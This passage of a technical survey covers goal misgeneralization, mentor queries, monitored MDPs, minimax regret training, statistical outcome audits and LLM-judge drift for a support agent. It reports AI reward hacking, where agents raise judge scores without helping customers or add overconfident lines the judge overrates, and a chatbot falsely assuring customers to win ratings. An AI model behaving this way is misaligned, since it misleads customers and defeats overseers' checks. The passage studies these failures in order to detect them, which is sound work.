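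These tests mostly cover agents that become less capable, for example in a larger maze or a harder CoinRun level. A struggling agent may well hesitate between actions, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal has less reason to hesitate. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how well action-based triggers would catch goal misgeneralization.

### A guarantee when errors are irreversible

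A support agent can't restore records it has permanently deleted, whereas an agent that has run past a coin can turn around. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem of irreversible mistakes with "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

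The agent can't ask every time, so it has to apply old answers to new situations. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and let m(s) be the action the mentor would take there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two situations s and s′,

$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \;\leq\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

If the agent in situation s uses the mentor's answer from situation s′, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of distance, and the situations would have to be described in a way that puts the two spots far apart.

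At each step of the algorithm, a learning rule proposes an action. The agent takes it if its stored answers include a situation within a distance ε of the current one in which the mentor chose that action. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer. It also asks at random on a small share of steps and uses the answers to improve the learning rule.

Suppose the learning rule proposes something other than the mentor's choice R times during a run. The agent goes ahead with a proposed action only if the mentor has chosen it in a situation within ε of the current one, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, and the total is at most LεR. For longer runs, the algorithm sets ε lower and asks more random questions in total, so that this bound goes to zero. The total risk has to fall, not just the average per step, because a small risk on each of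 a million steps can add up to near-certain catastrophe.

In a run of T steps where n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constant factors, Plaut and colleagues' bounds allow an agent to ask questions on about 3% of steps in a million-step run if one number describes the situation, 10% if two do, and 53% if ten do. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. They acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than asking at every step when many numbers describe the situation, and suggest that an initial set of examples could improve them considerably.

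By the same rough count, most of the questions are random. For one number and a million steps, the bound allows about 1,000 questions prompted by unfamiliar situations and 32,000 random ones. In CoinRun, random questions helped because some happened to come early. Here the agent uses the answer to a random question only to learn what the mentor would do in future, not for the step on which it asks.

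The agent also learns only from the mentor and never sees a reward, so a misleading training reward cannot affect it. However, it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor misunderstands a contract, for example, the agent will learn the same misunderstanding.

The theorem assumes that the agent can measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They call such a detector a major open problem. In CoinRun, if the distance were computed from features that leave out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle would look familiar, and the agent would run right without asking for help.

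### Paying to see the reward

An agent could ask how well it has done instead of what to do. A monitored Markov decision process models this situation. At each step, the agent chooses an action in its environment and, in some versions, also whether to request feedback. The environment always generates a true reward, but a separate process, the monitor, either shows it to the agent or shows nothing. The agent aims to maximize the total true reward, seen or unseen, minus any penalties for requesting feedback. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The task stays the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

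*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that watered eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot gained 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first experiment, it could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its reward.

An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero has a bad incentive to keep asking for feedback. Watering a dry plant seems to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it asks, after the 0.2 penalty for asking, and nothing if it doesn't. In the experiment, such an agent never stopped asking. Another agent, which learned only from steps where it saw the reward, kept asking whenever it watered a plant. A third trained a reward model on the rewards it had seen and used the model's predictions for every step. It soon stopped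 asking and came close to the best possible score.

The best policy in this experiment never asks, because the reward never changes and a robot that can already predict it has nothing left to learn. In a real deployment, that would be a weakness. If the owner later bought plants that need different care, a robot that had learned to stop asking would have no way to find out.

In the next experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room and could not request more. It still watered plants about equally well in both halves. Mohammedalamen and Bowling divided the reward model's mean squared error in the right half by its error in the left half and got 1.004, so the model was practically as accurate where it had never received feedback.

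Then they put four cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus loses 1 point, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though they looked different to it. The reward model's error in the unmonitored half was now more than two billion times its error in the monitored half. Predicting +1 for a cactus instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the error in the monitored half must have been almost zero, and testing the reward model there would not have revealed the problem.

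### Planning for the worst of several reward models

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained an ensemble of 500 reward models with different random starting points. Their method repeatedly draws ten of these models and improves the current policy's average score under the ones where it does worst. The "5-of-10" version uses the five worst models, and the more cautious "1-of-10" version uses only the worst one. The policy therefore learns to leave a plant alone when the models' predictions about it differ, much as the cautious robot in Lavaland went around the lava.

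In this test, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had new kinds of plants. The robot sees each kind as a three-digit code, with 1,1,0 for an ordinary plant and 0,1,1 for a cactus. The table gives waterings per episode for a policy trained on one reward model, and the cautious policies' waterings as multiples of that number.

| Plant | One reward model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
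|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | ×1.30 | ×1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | ×1.17 | ×1.16 |
| New kind 1,0,0 | 4.01 | ×0.20 | ×0.19 |
| New kind 1,1,1 | 0.10 | ×0.56 | ×0.41 |
| New kind 0,1,0 | 0.01 | ×0.27 | ×0.25 |

With one reward model, the robot watered the kind coded 1,0,0 about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling think the robot watered it because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's, which made it look like a "super-plant". The confidence interval for the 1,0,0 figure runs from 0.81 to 8.02, so the extrapolation seems to have varied greatly between training runs. The cautious policies watered this kind about a fifth as often, while watering ordinary plants more. No policy watered the two remaining kinds.

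These counts of waterings measure the robot's caution, but not whether the new plants needed water. The robot had also already seen cacti, so it had evidence that some plants should stay dry. In the earlier experiment, it had feedback only on kinds of plants that were good to water when dry. All 500 models might have extrapolated that to cacti, in which case planning for the worst of them would have changed nothing.

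### When no policy can be known to be best

Several reward functions may be consistent with everything an agent could ever observe. A monitored decision process is solvable if some policy is optimal under all of them. If no policy is, the process is unsolvable, and the agent can never determine whether its policy is optimal. The process is hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of these reward functions, as when the agent never sees any reward.

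The half-monitored room is unsolvable. The robot did well there only because its network treated plants on the right like plants on the left. Its feedback was equally consistent with a room in which the plants on the right should stay dry. The same extrapolation worked for ordinary plants but failed for cacti, and the robot could not have learned which case it was in, however much more feedback it got from the left half.

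Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if every reward the agent can never see were as low as possible. In their example, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It should take the gold, even if the third path really leads to the treasure. For the support agent, handing over a ticket could be the equivalent of taking the gold. If nobody ever checks what happens after it settles a certain kind of dispute, it should assume that settling one has the worst possible result and pass the dispute to a colleague.

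Pessimism can also stop an agent from learning about rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between episodes where the agent seeks out rewards it has never seen and episodes where it acts on what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest. They tested this in a small grid where the agent had to switch on a monitor to see its reward. It lost 0.2 points for each step the monitor was on, and even then saw its reward only 5% of the time. It still learned to reach the treasure and avoid the cells whose rewards it could never see.

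They also prove a limit on how many steps the agent can do clearly worse than this cautious standard. The limit is inversely proportional to the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so rewards that appear 5% of the time can require about twenty times as many steps as rewards that always appear. The method works only in small worlds because it counts visits to each situation. It also assumes a truthful monitor, which the support agent's judge would not be.

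### Repairing the goal instead

If an agent has learned the wrong goal, developers could try to correct the goal rather than teach the agent when to ask for help. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, which corresponded to reaching the right end and getting the coin. A human looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with that hypothesis as its reward.

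In 50,000 test levels, this agent got the coin 71.7% of the time. An agent with ordinary training got it 59.1% of the time, and a program that always moved right ran into it 55.5% of the time. A "prudent" version that maximized the average of the two hypotheses, without any human choice, got it 65.4% of the time.

In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the human answered a single question about the goal, whereas the agent in Trinh and colleagues' experiment had to ask repeatedly what to do next. Armstrong and colleagues' method works only if the right goal is among the hypotheses and the agent can collect observations from the new environment before it has to act well there. The human's choice is information about the reward, so their claim that the method uses no new reward information is strictly true only of the prudent version. They also tested the method on only one game, and the agent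 still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

Another way to repair the goal is to change the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But developers have to know that the coin's position matters before they can make this change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that automatically searches for levels that reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal.

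In one of their tasks, a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose it is somewhere else in one of every 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner finds it in the other 999, for an average score of 0.999. Ordinary training maximizes this average and can easily settle on a policy this close to the best.

A policy's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the score the policy gets. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 in most levels but 1 in the unusual one. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. A policy that got the best possible score in every level would have no regret, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training comes within 0.01 of that, the policy scores at most 0.01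 below the best possible on average in any mix of those levels, including the mix it meets after deployment.

With ordinary training on the cheese task, the mouse learned to look for the cheese only if it was away from the corner in at least about 10% of levels. With the adversarial methods, 1% was enough. The strongest version, which used the exact best possible score for every level, learned the right goal in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

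Without that information, the adversary had to estimate the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. This failed in a harder task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The agent was unlikely to score highly in the revealing levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated the best possible score there, and its most flexible version did worse than ordinary training. When no training level was revealing, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create revealing levels.

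It would also help to know in advance which goal a given kind of training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem and tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

Minimax regret training doesn't require developers to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but they must be able to produce the situations that would reveal that goal before deployment. If developers can't, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest asking for help as an alternative. The reward must also be right in those situations, where rewards are often least reliable. For example, if the support company's judge overrates confident replies to unusual complaints, an adversary that seeks out such complaints will train the agent to write more of those replies.

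## How can audits of outcomes show that a reward has drifted?

Unlike pessimistic planning and retraining on revealing levels, an audit does not rely on the reward being right about any unfamiliar situations. The support company draws tickets at random and compares the share that failed with the share it expected from the judge's scores. The judge affects neither which tickets the company draws nor what counts as a failure, so the audit reveals an error that all five judges share as readily as one that only a single judge makes.

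### How many tickets to check

The failure rate in a random sample differs from the true rate by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the difference for any outcome scored between 0 and 1. After n checks, the true rate is more than w above the observed rate with probability at most δ, where

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), about 600 checks reduce w to 5 percentage points, and about 15,000 reduce it to 1 point. These are one-sided bounds. To bound the true rate from above and below at once, the company needs about 740 checks for a margin of 5 points.

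The formula does not include the total number of tickets, so 600 checks are as informative about ten million tickets as about ten thousand. But a margin one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many checks. A company that checks 200 tickets a week has a margin of 8.7 points after one week and 5 points after three, and would need 75 weeks to reach 1 point.

Large failures show up much sooner. For the judge that approved 97% of billing replies when only 60% of the problems were solved, 50 random checks would typically find about 20 failures, or 40%. With a margin of 17 points, the company could conclude that at least 23% of the replies fail, although the judge rejected only 3%.

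Hoeffding's formula also allows for the greatest possible variation in the outcomes, so its bound is looser than necessary when failures are rare. If 600 checks find no failures, an exact calculation puts the true rate below 0.5%, while Hoeffding's formula can only put it below 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compared several bounds in a simulation and found that those that adapt to the variation in the data were much tighter. With 1,000 checked cases, their upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate.

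### Looking every week

These margins hold when the company fixes the sample size in advance and checks the sample once. But a company will want to check its agent every week. If each weekly sample has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Pooling all the tickets checked so far makes the weekly looks less independent, but repeated looks still raise the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of outcomes with a constant average and computed a standard 90% lower bound on that average. When they computed the bound once, it was wrong in about 10% of runs, as intended. When they recomputed it as new data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied a common industry test to streams of scores with no drift. After every new observation,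 the test compares a rolling window of recent scores with a baseline at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

The remedy is a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, which statisticians call a confidence sequence. Betting offers one way to construct it. Suppose the company wants to know whether more than 10% of tickets fail. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on every checked ticket. A failure doubles the money, and a success leaves eight ninths of it. If exactly 10% of tickets fail, the average multiplier is

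$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

so the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance that it ever reaches $20 to 1 in 20, however often the company looks. If 20% of tickets fail, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per check and reaches $20 after roughly 70 checks. The company can place the same kind of bet against every possible failure rate. The lowest rate that no bet has yet ruled out is its lower bound.

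### When to raise the alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn such bounds into an alarm rule. Before deployment, the company checks a sample of outcomes and computes an upper bound U₀ on the initial failure rate. It also chooses a tolerance ε, the increase it is willing to accept. After deployment, it updates a lower bound L_t on the average failure rate so far, and it raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

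If 10% of 1,000 tickets failed before deployment, U₀, the upper bound on the failure rate before deployment, might be 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds 17.5%. A false alarm requires at least one of these bounds to be wrong, so if each has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even over years of monitoring. The guarantee requires independent outcomes with a bounded loss, but it holds however the kinds of ticket change over time. It also holds when outcomes arrive late, though with a seven-day check the alarm comes at least a week after the failures that trigger it.

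The rule ignores changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Shifting the digits sideways looks like the mildest distortion to a human, but only that one consistently raised the network's error rate beyond the tolerance. An anomaly detector like those in the CoinRun experiments may flag tickets about a new product because they look unfamiliar, even if the agent handles them well. An outcome audit would raise no alarm then, but could raise one if the agent started to mishandle familiar-looking tickets.

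The average failure rate since deployment (the "running risk") responds slowly after a long good period. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of tickets for 40 weeks and then on 30%. Even if the company knows every outcome, the average does not pass 17.5% until 24 weeks after the change. To respond faster, the company can start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee against false alarms then becomes weaker. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until the first one is at least 100 weeks.

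Under this rule, the agent keeps working until there is strong evidence of harm. Overseers could instead let it work alone only while an upper bound on its failure rate stays below a limit. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that such a rule can trigger a fallback at a safe level of risk, because the bound is still well above the actual failure rate. After 200 checks with 10% failures, the upper bound is almost 19%. With a limit of 17.5%, the company would hand all tickets to humans, even though a 10% failure rate is safe. That may be reasonable for an agent that can delete records, but it seems excessive for one that answers questions about delivery times.

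An alarm shows that failures have increased, but it doesn't show why. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses. The support company might first send the affected kind of ticket to colleagues, then find out whether the judge, the agent or the product had changed.

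### Adding cheap labels

Each outcome check may take a phone call, so a way to monitor failures without them would be useful. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. They flagged cases whose predicted error passed a threshold, chosen so that the flagged cases were mostly real errors, and tracked the share of flagged cases after deployment. In a test on US census data from different states and years, this method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with few false alarms, while averaging the predicted errors detected 1%.

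The method's guarantee depends on false alarms not becoming more common after deployment. Nobody can confirm this without checking outcomes, just as nobody can separate shared error from quality using the judges' scores alone.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine cheap labels on many cases with true labels on a few. Let c be the cheap label, for example the judge's verdict that a reply failed, and h the result of the outcome check. The estimated failure rate is

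$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar c_{\text{many}} + \left(\bar h_{\text{few}} - \eta\,\bar c_{\text{few}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages, "few" refers to the audited tickets and "many" to the others. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose η = 1 and the judge marks 3% of 3,000 unaudited replies as failures. It also marks 3% of another 200 replies, randomly chosen for audit, but the audit finds that 40% of those customers still have their problem. The estimated failure rate is 3% + (40% − 3%) = 40%. The judge's error cancels out because it has the same average in both groups. If the judge had marked 6% of the unaudited replies, the estimate would be 43%, because the audited sample would appear to contain fewer bad tickets than usual.

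The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, as long as the company sets η before it sees the new data. The alarm's false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the judge's quality. But a bad judge adds little precision. The paper's variance formula implies that, with 15 judge labels per outcome check and the best choice of η, 200 checks give about the same precision as 370 checks without a judge if the judge's labels have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcomes, but only about the same as 220 if the correlation is 0.3. When a training reward has stopped tracking outcomes, its correlation with them is probably low, so the company should use some other model as the judge.

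Cheap labels can delay an alarm because they widen the range of values the estimate can take, and the bound has to allow for that wider range. They help only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from several standard benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer and 15 that another model had labeled. From step 200 on, the researchers added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate crossed the permitted level at about step 280. A monitor that used only the true answers raised the alarm at about step 530, and the combined method did so at about step 500. The alarm came earlier with better labelers, and also when the monitor adjusted η using past data:

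| Model that supplied the cheap labels | Average alarm step, η fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best labeler cut the delay after the crossing by about a third, from about 250 steps to 170, which is useful but modest. The monitors were also lenient, by default allowing a 25% probability of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed every alarm. The questions also had answer keys, which another language model can often reproduce. It is harder to predict from the text of a reply whether a customer will write again next week.

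### Averages and references that mislead

A random sample of all tickets can miss a failure in one small group. Suppose 10% of tickets fail in every group, and then the failure rate for billing disputes, which make up 5% of tickets, jumps to 60%. The overall rate rises only to 12.5%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. Li simulated a decline confined to one topic and one quality criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline when sampling 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, but a monitor with a separate test for each combination of topic and criterion detected it at the same sampling rates. However, separate tests share the false-alarm allowance, so each needs stronger evidence, which takes longer to collect in small groups. The company must also know which groups to separate.

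Companies often use a strong language model instead of a human to judge an agent's results, and the provider may update that model without notice. A falling score could then mean that the agent got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li addresses this with a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the anchors never change, a shift in their scores means the judge has changed.

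With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five items, the method detected a silent switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Li also gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered its scores for an unchanged product. The method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed an artificial drop in the judge's scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for the product went off long before the anchors revealed the change.

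Anchors do not reveal when an agent has learned to exploit an unchanged judge. If the agent starts ending every reply with a confident line that the judge overrates, the judge's scores on the old answers stay the same. To detect this, the company has to check the outcomes of new replies.

### Does a higher score mean a better agent?

A company also uses the judge to decide which new versions of its agent to release. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies this decision for a support agent with the same goal as the company's. Companies usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts on single replies with human verdicts. But before they release a change because it scored higher, they need to know whether changes that raise the score also tend to raise the share of problems solved.

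In drug trials, a blood marker may correlate with survival across patients, yet a drug that improves the marker may fail to prolong life. Similarly, one update to a support agent might raise its score by making instructions clearer, which helps customers, while another might raise it by making replies sound more certain, which leads customers to follow wrong advice. Human readers may agree with the judge about every reply, because they too see only the text, not what the customer did next.

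Schultzberg proves that the two kinds of validity are independent by constructing two extreme cases. In the first, every update affects customers only through the score, but a higher score helps them in half of the updates and harms them in the other half. Using the score's rise to predict whether an update helped is then no better than guessing. In the second, the score's rise equals the real improvement in every update, although the score does not cause the improvement.

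In real deployments, judges' scores have both disagreed and agreed with customer outcomes. In the trial by Stoianov and colleagues, a judge calibrated against human annotations rated the version that closed fewer conversations higher. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement in tests of ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card delivery at the bank Nubank. The versions with the largest drops in judged failures, about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction, 37 points. A version with hardly any judged improvement brought almost no gain in satisfaction. However, the developers had used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions, so customers never saw those that scored lowest. Satisfaction surveys right after a conversation also cannot show whether the problem comes back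 a few days later.

### A rule for releasing changes

Schultzberg proposes that a company learn the relationship from its own past changes. For each, it needs the change in the score and the result of an A/B test, which assigns customers at random to the old or the new version and compares outcomes. For a new change with a measured score gain x, the company then estimates the probability that the real effect τ is zero or negative. It releases the change without a test if

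$$P(\tau \le 0 \mid x) \le \alpha$$

and rejects it if the probability of a positive effect is at most α. Otherwise it runs an A/B test.

In Schultzberg's example, true score gains average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the measured gains have a standard error of 1 point. Real effects on the share of problems solved average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. The score gain explains 60% of the variation in the real effect. If both follow bell curves, a measured gain of x predicts a real effect of about

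$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

points, with a standard deviation of 0.216. At x = 2.94, the predicted effect is 0.277 points, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 10% chance that the change does nothing or does harm. With α = 10%, the company can therefore release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points. It rejects those that lower it by more than 3.02 and tests everything in between. The rule releases about 14% of changes, rejects 6% and still sends 80% to a test.

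The threshold falls to 1.85 points if the score explains 90% of the real effect, and rises to 4.84 if it explains 30%. It also rises when the score is noisy. Chance errors in the scores and in the A/B tests make the relationship between the score and the real effect look weaker in the company's records than it is. In the example, the score would appear to explain 24% of the variation instead of 60%. Schultzberg corrects for these errors by subtracting the known measurement noise.

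A larger problem is that the rule is reliable only if the next change resembles the past ones. Suppose a company pools small prompt edits with full model replacements, and the replacements raise both the score and the outcome far more. The score can then appear to explain 81% of the variation in outcomes even if it predicts nothing within either group. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. About 26% of the released changes were then useless or harmful, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%.

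### A judge that treats new replies differently

The rule also fails if the judge scores the new version's replies more strictly or leniently than the old one's. Schultzberg gives an example in which the old version solves 63% of tickets and the new one 65%, a real gain of 2 points. The judge recognizes 90% of the old version's good replies and wrongly approves 5% of its bad ones, so the old version scores

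$$0.90 \times 63 + 0.05 \times 37 = 58.55$$

Now suppose the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's style and recognizes only 87% of its good replies. The new version scores

$$0.87 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 35 = 58.30$$

and the real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25. Scoring more replies only makes this wrong answer more precise. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the gain would merely shrink to 1.7 points.

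Training against a judge is more likely to produce the opposite bias, because training favors replies that the judge overrates. If an update left the real rate at 63% but the judge recognized 95% of the new version's good replies, the score would rise by 3.15 points. That exceeds the 2.94-point threshold, so the company would release a useless change without a test. To detect this bias, the company needs human labels for replies from both versions.

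### How acting on the score removes the evidence

Before the company adopts the rule, it has A/B tested every past change. Afterwards, it tests only changes that change the score by between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. It relies on the score alone for larger gains, so it no longer learns how they affect customers. If developers find ways to raise the score without helping anyone, the results of the remaining tests may look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that the data from the tested changes are compatible with any share of harmful changes among the untested releases, from none to all.

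The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the would-be releases anyway. Because the sample is random, the results are representative of all the releases. In the example, released changes should raise the share of problems solved by 0.38 points on average, and the audits can show when they fall short. The release doesn't have to wait, since the company only needs to keep a small share of customers on the old version for comparison.

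Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, pushing the true score gain beyond 2 points made outcomes worse, as in reward hacking. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were useless or harmful, three times the promised limit. Monitoring only the regular A/B tests detected this reversal in 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of releases, about eight per period, it detected the reversal in 96% of runs, a median of 3.5 periods after it began.

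An audit rate of 0.4 is high, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open. Auditing at a lower rate would still reveal the break eventually, but it would take longer, especially if the company releases few changes. The simulation also covered only one kind of break, a fairly severe one. The argument for random audits does not depend on these numbers, though, because without random audits no amount of data from the tested changes could show whether the reward had drifted.

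Deferral removes evidence in the same way. If the support agent hands over the tickets it is unsure about and the company reviews only those, the company never learns how well the agent handles the tickets it closes confidently. A misleading reward causes most of its harm on the confidently closed tickets, so the audit has to include them too.

Schultzberg also applied the release rule to real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested competing headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 pairs of headlines, the difference in ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the real effects, after correction for noise. The release threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule sent every change to an A/B test, which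 is the right behavior when a company's score is uninformative. The result is weak evidence about judges in general, because clarity and clicks are different goals and Schultzberg chose the mismatch deliberately.

### Harms that random audits miss

Rare failures seldom appear in a random sample. If the agent wrongly deletes a customer's records in one of every 10,000 tickets, a random sample of 600 tickets has only a 6% chance of including one. Finding no wrongful deletions in that sample would still be compatible with a rate of 50 per 10,000 tickets. The company would need to check about 30,000 tickets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

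Auditors can search for such failures deliberately. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses selected test cases to cover what the logs of an agent's normal work miss. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when auditors choose each new case based on earlier results. A targeted search can show that a failure exists, but its raw hit rate does not estimate how often customers encounter it.

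Audits detect harm only after it has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Suppose the agent closes 10,000 tickets a week and its failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The betting test typically has to check 70 tickets to detect the change. At 200 checks a week, sampling them takes about two and a half days, and their outcomes take another week to arrive. By then, about 1,350 more customers than usual will have unsolved problems. In Schultzberg's simulation, the audited company still released 23 useless or harmful changes per run after the break, compared with 59 without audits.

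A gradual release limits this damage. Gupta and colleagues started each new version on 1% of traffic. In the example, that would be 100 tickets a week, and the company could check all of them. It would then typically detect the doubled failure rate after about 17 additional failures instead of 1,350. But this helps only if the fault is there from the start, and 17 deleted accounts may already be too many. So the agent should still need a colleague's consent to delete anything, whatever the audits have found.

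An audit misses harm that appears after the period it covers. If the agent moves a customer to a plan whose price doubles after a year, a seven-day check will record a success. The company could follow a small random group of customers for a full year, but it would probably have replaced the agent long before the results came in.

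## Which outcomes should be checked, and can the check be fooled?

The seven-day check that misses next year's price increase is a proxy, and so is any other outcome check a company could afford. Such a check improves on the training reward only if it fails in different cases and the agent can't raise its result without doing what the overseers want. Whether it meets those conditions depends on when someone makes the check, how much they can see, and whether the agent can influence them.

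### Ratings before and after the consequences

If the company asks customers to rate each conversation as soon as it ends, they can only predict whether the advice will work, and they base that prediction largely on what the agent has just told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings rewards an agent for raising people's hopes.

Say a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one is worth +1 to them, buying one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely assures them that a certain set has 8K, and they become 90% sure of it. The purchase now looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the chatbot gets a better rating than it would for an honest answer. If b is the customer's belief about the state of the world s after the conversation, and V(s, a) is the value of their decision a, an immediate rating reflects

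$$\sum_s b(s)\,V(s,a)$$

The chatbot can raise this sum by changing b. Liang and colleagues replace b with a distribution P that does not depend on what the chatbot said. The evaluator could wait for the real consequences, or a model could simulate them without reading the conversation:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,V(s,a)$$

The chatbot's words now affect its reward only through the decision they lead to. If the simulation gives the set a 20% chance of having 8K, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the honest answer earns more. The simulation only has to be roughly right, but if it put the chance at 60%, it would still reward the false assurance. Nothing the chatbot said could have caused that error, though.

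Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on what a check can miss by stopping early. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a period varies by at most R, then a check after N periods misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,R$$

With γ = 0.9 per week and R = 1, a check after one week can miss up to 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 after 20 weeks and 0.05 after 50. A seven-day check can therefore miss most of what matters if the consequences last for months.

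To test the idea, the researchers built a simulated store in which the chatbot has access to the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product, and compared the service of two chatbots, either right after the conversation or after learning whether its purchase met its requirement. They also computed the true utility of each decision: −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

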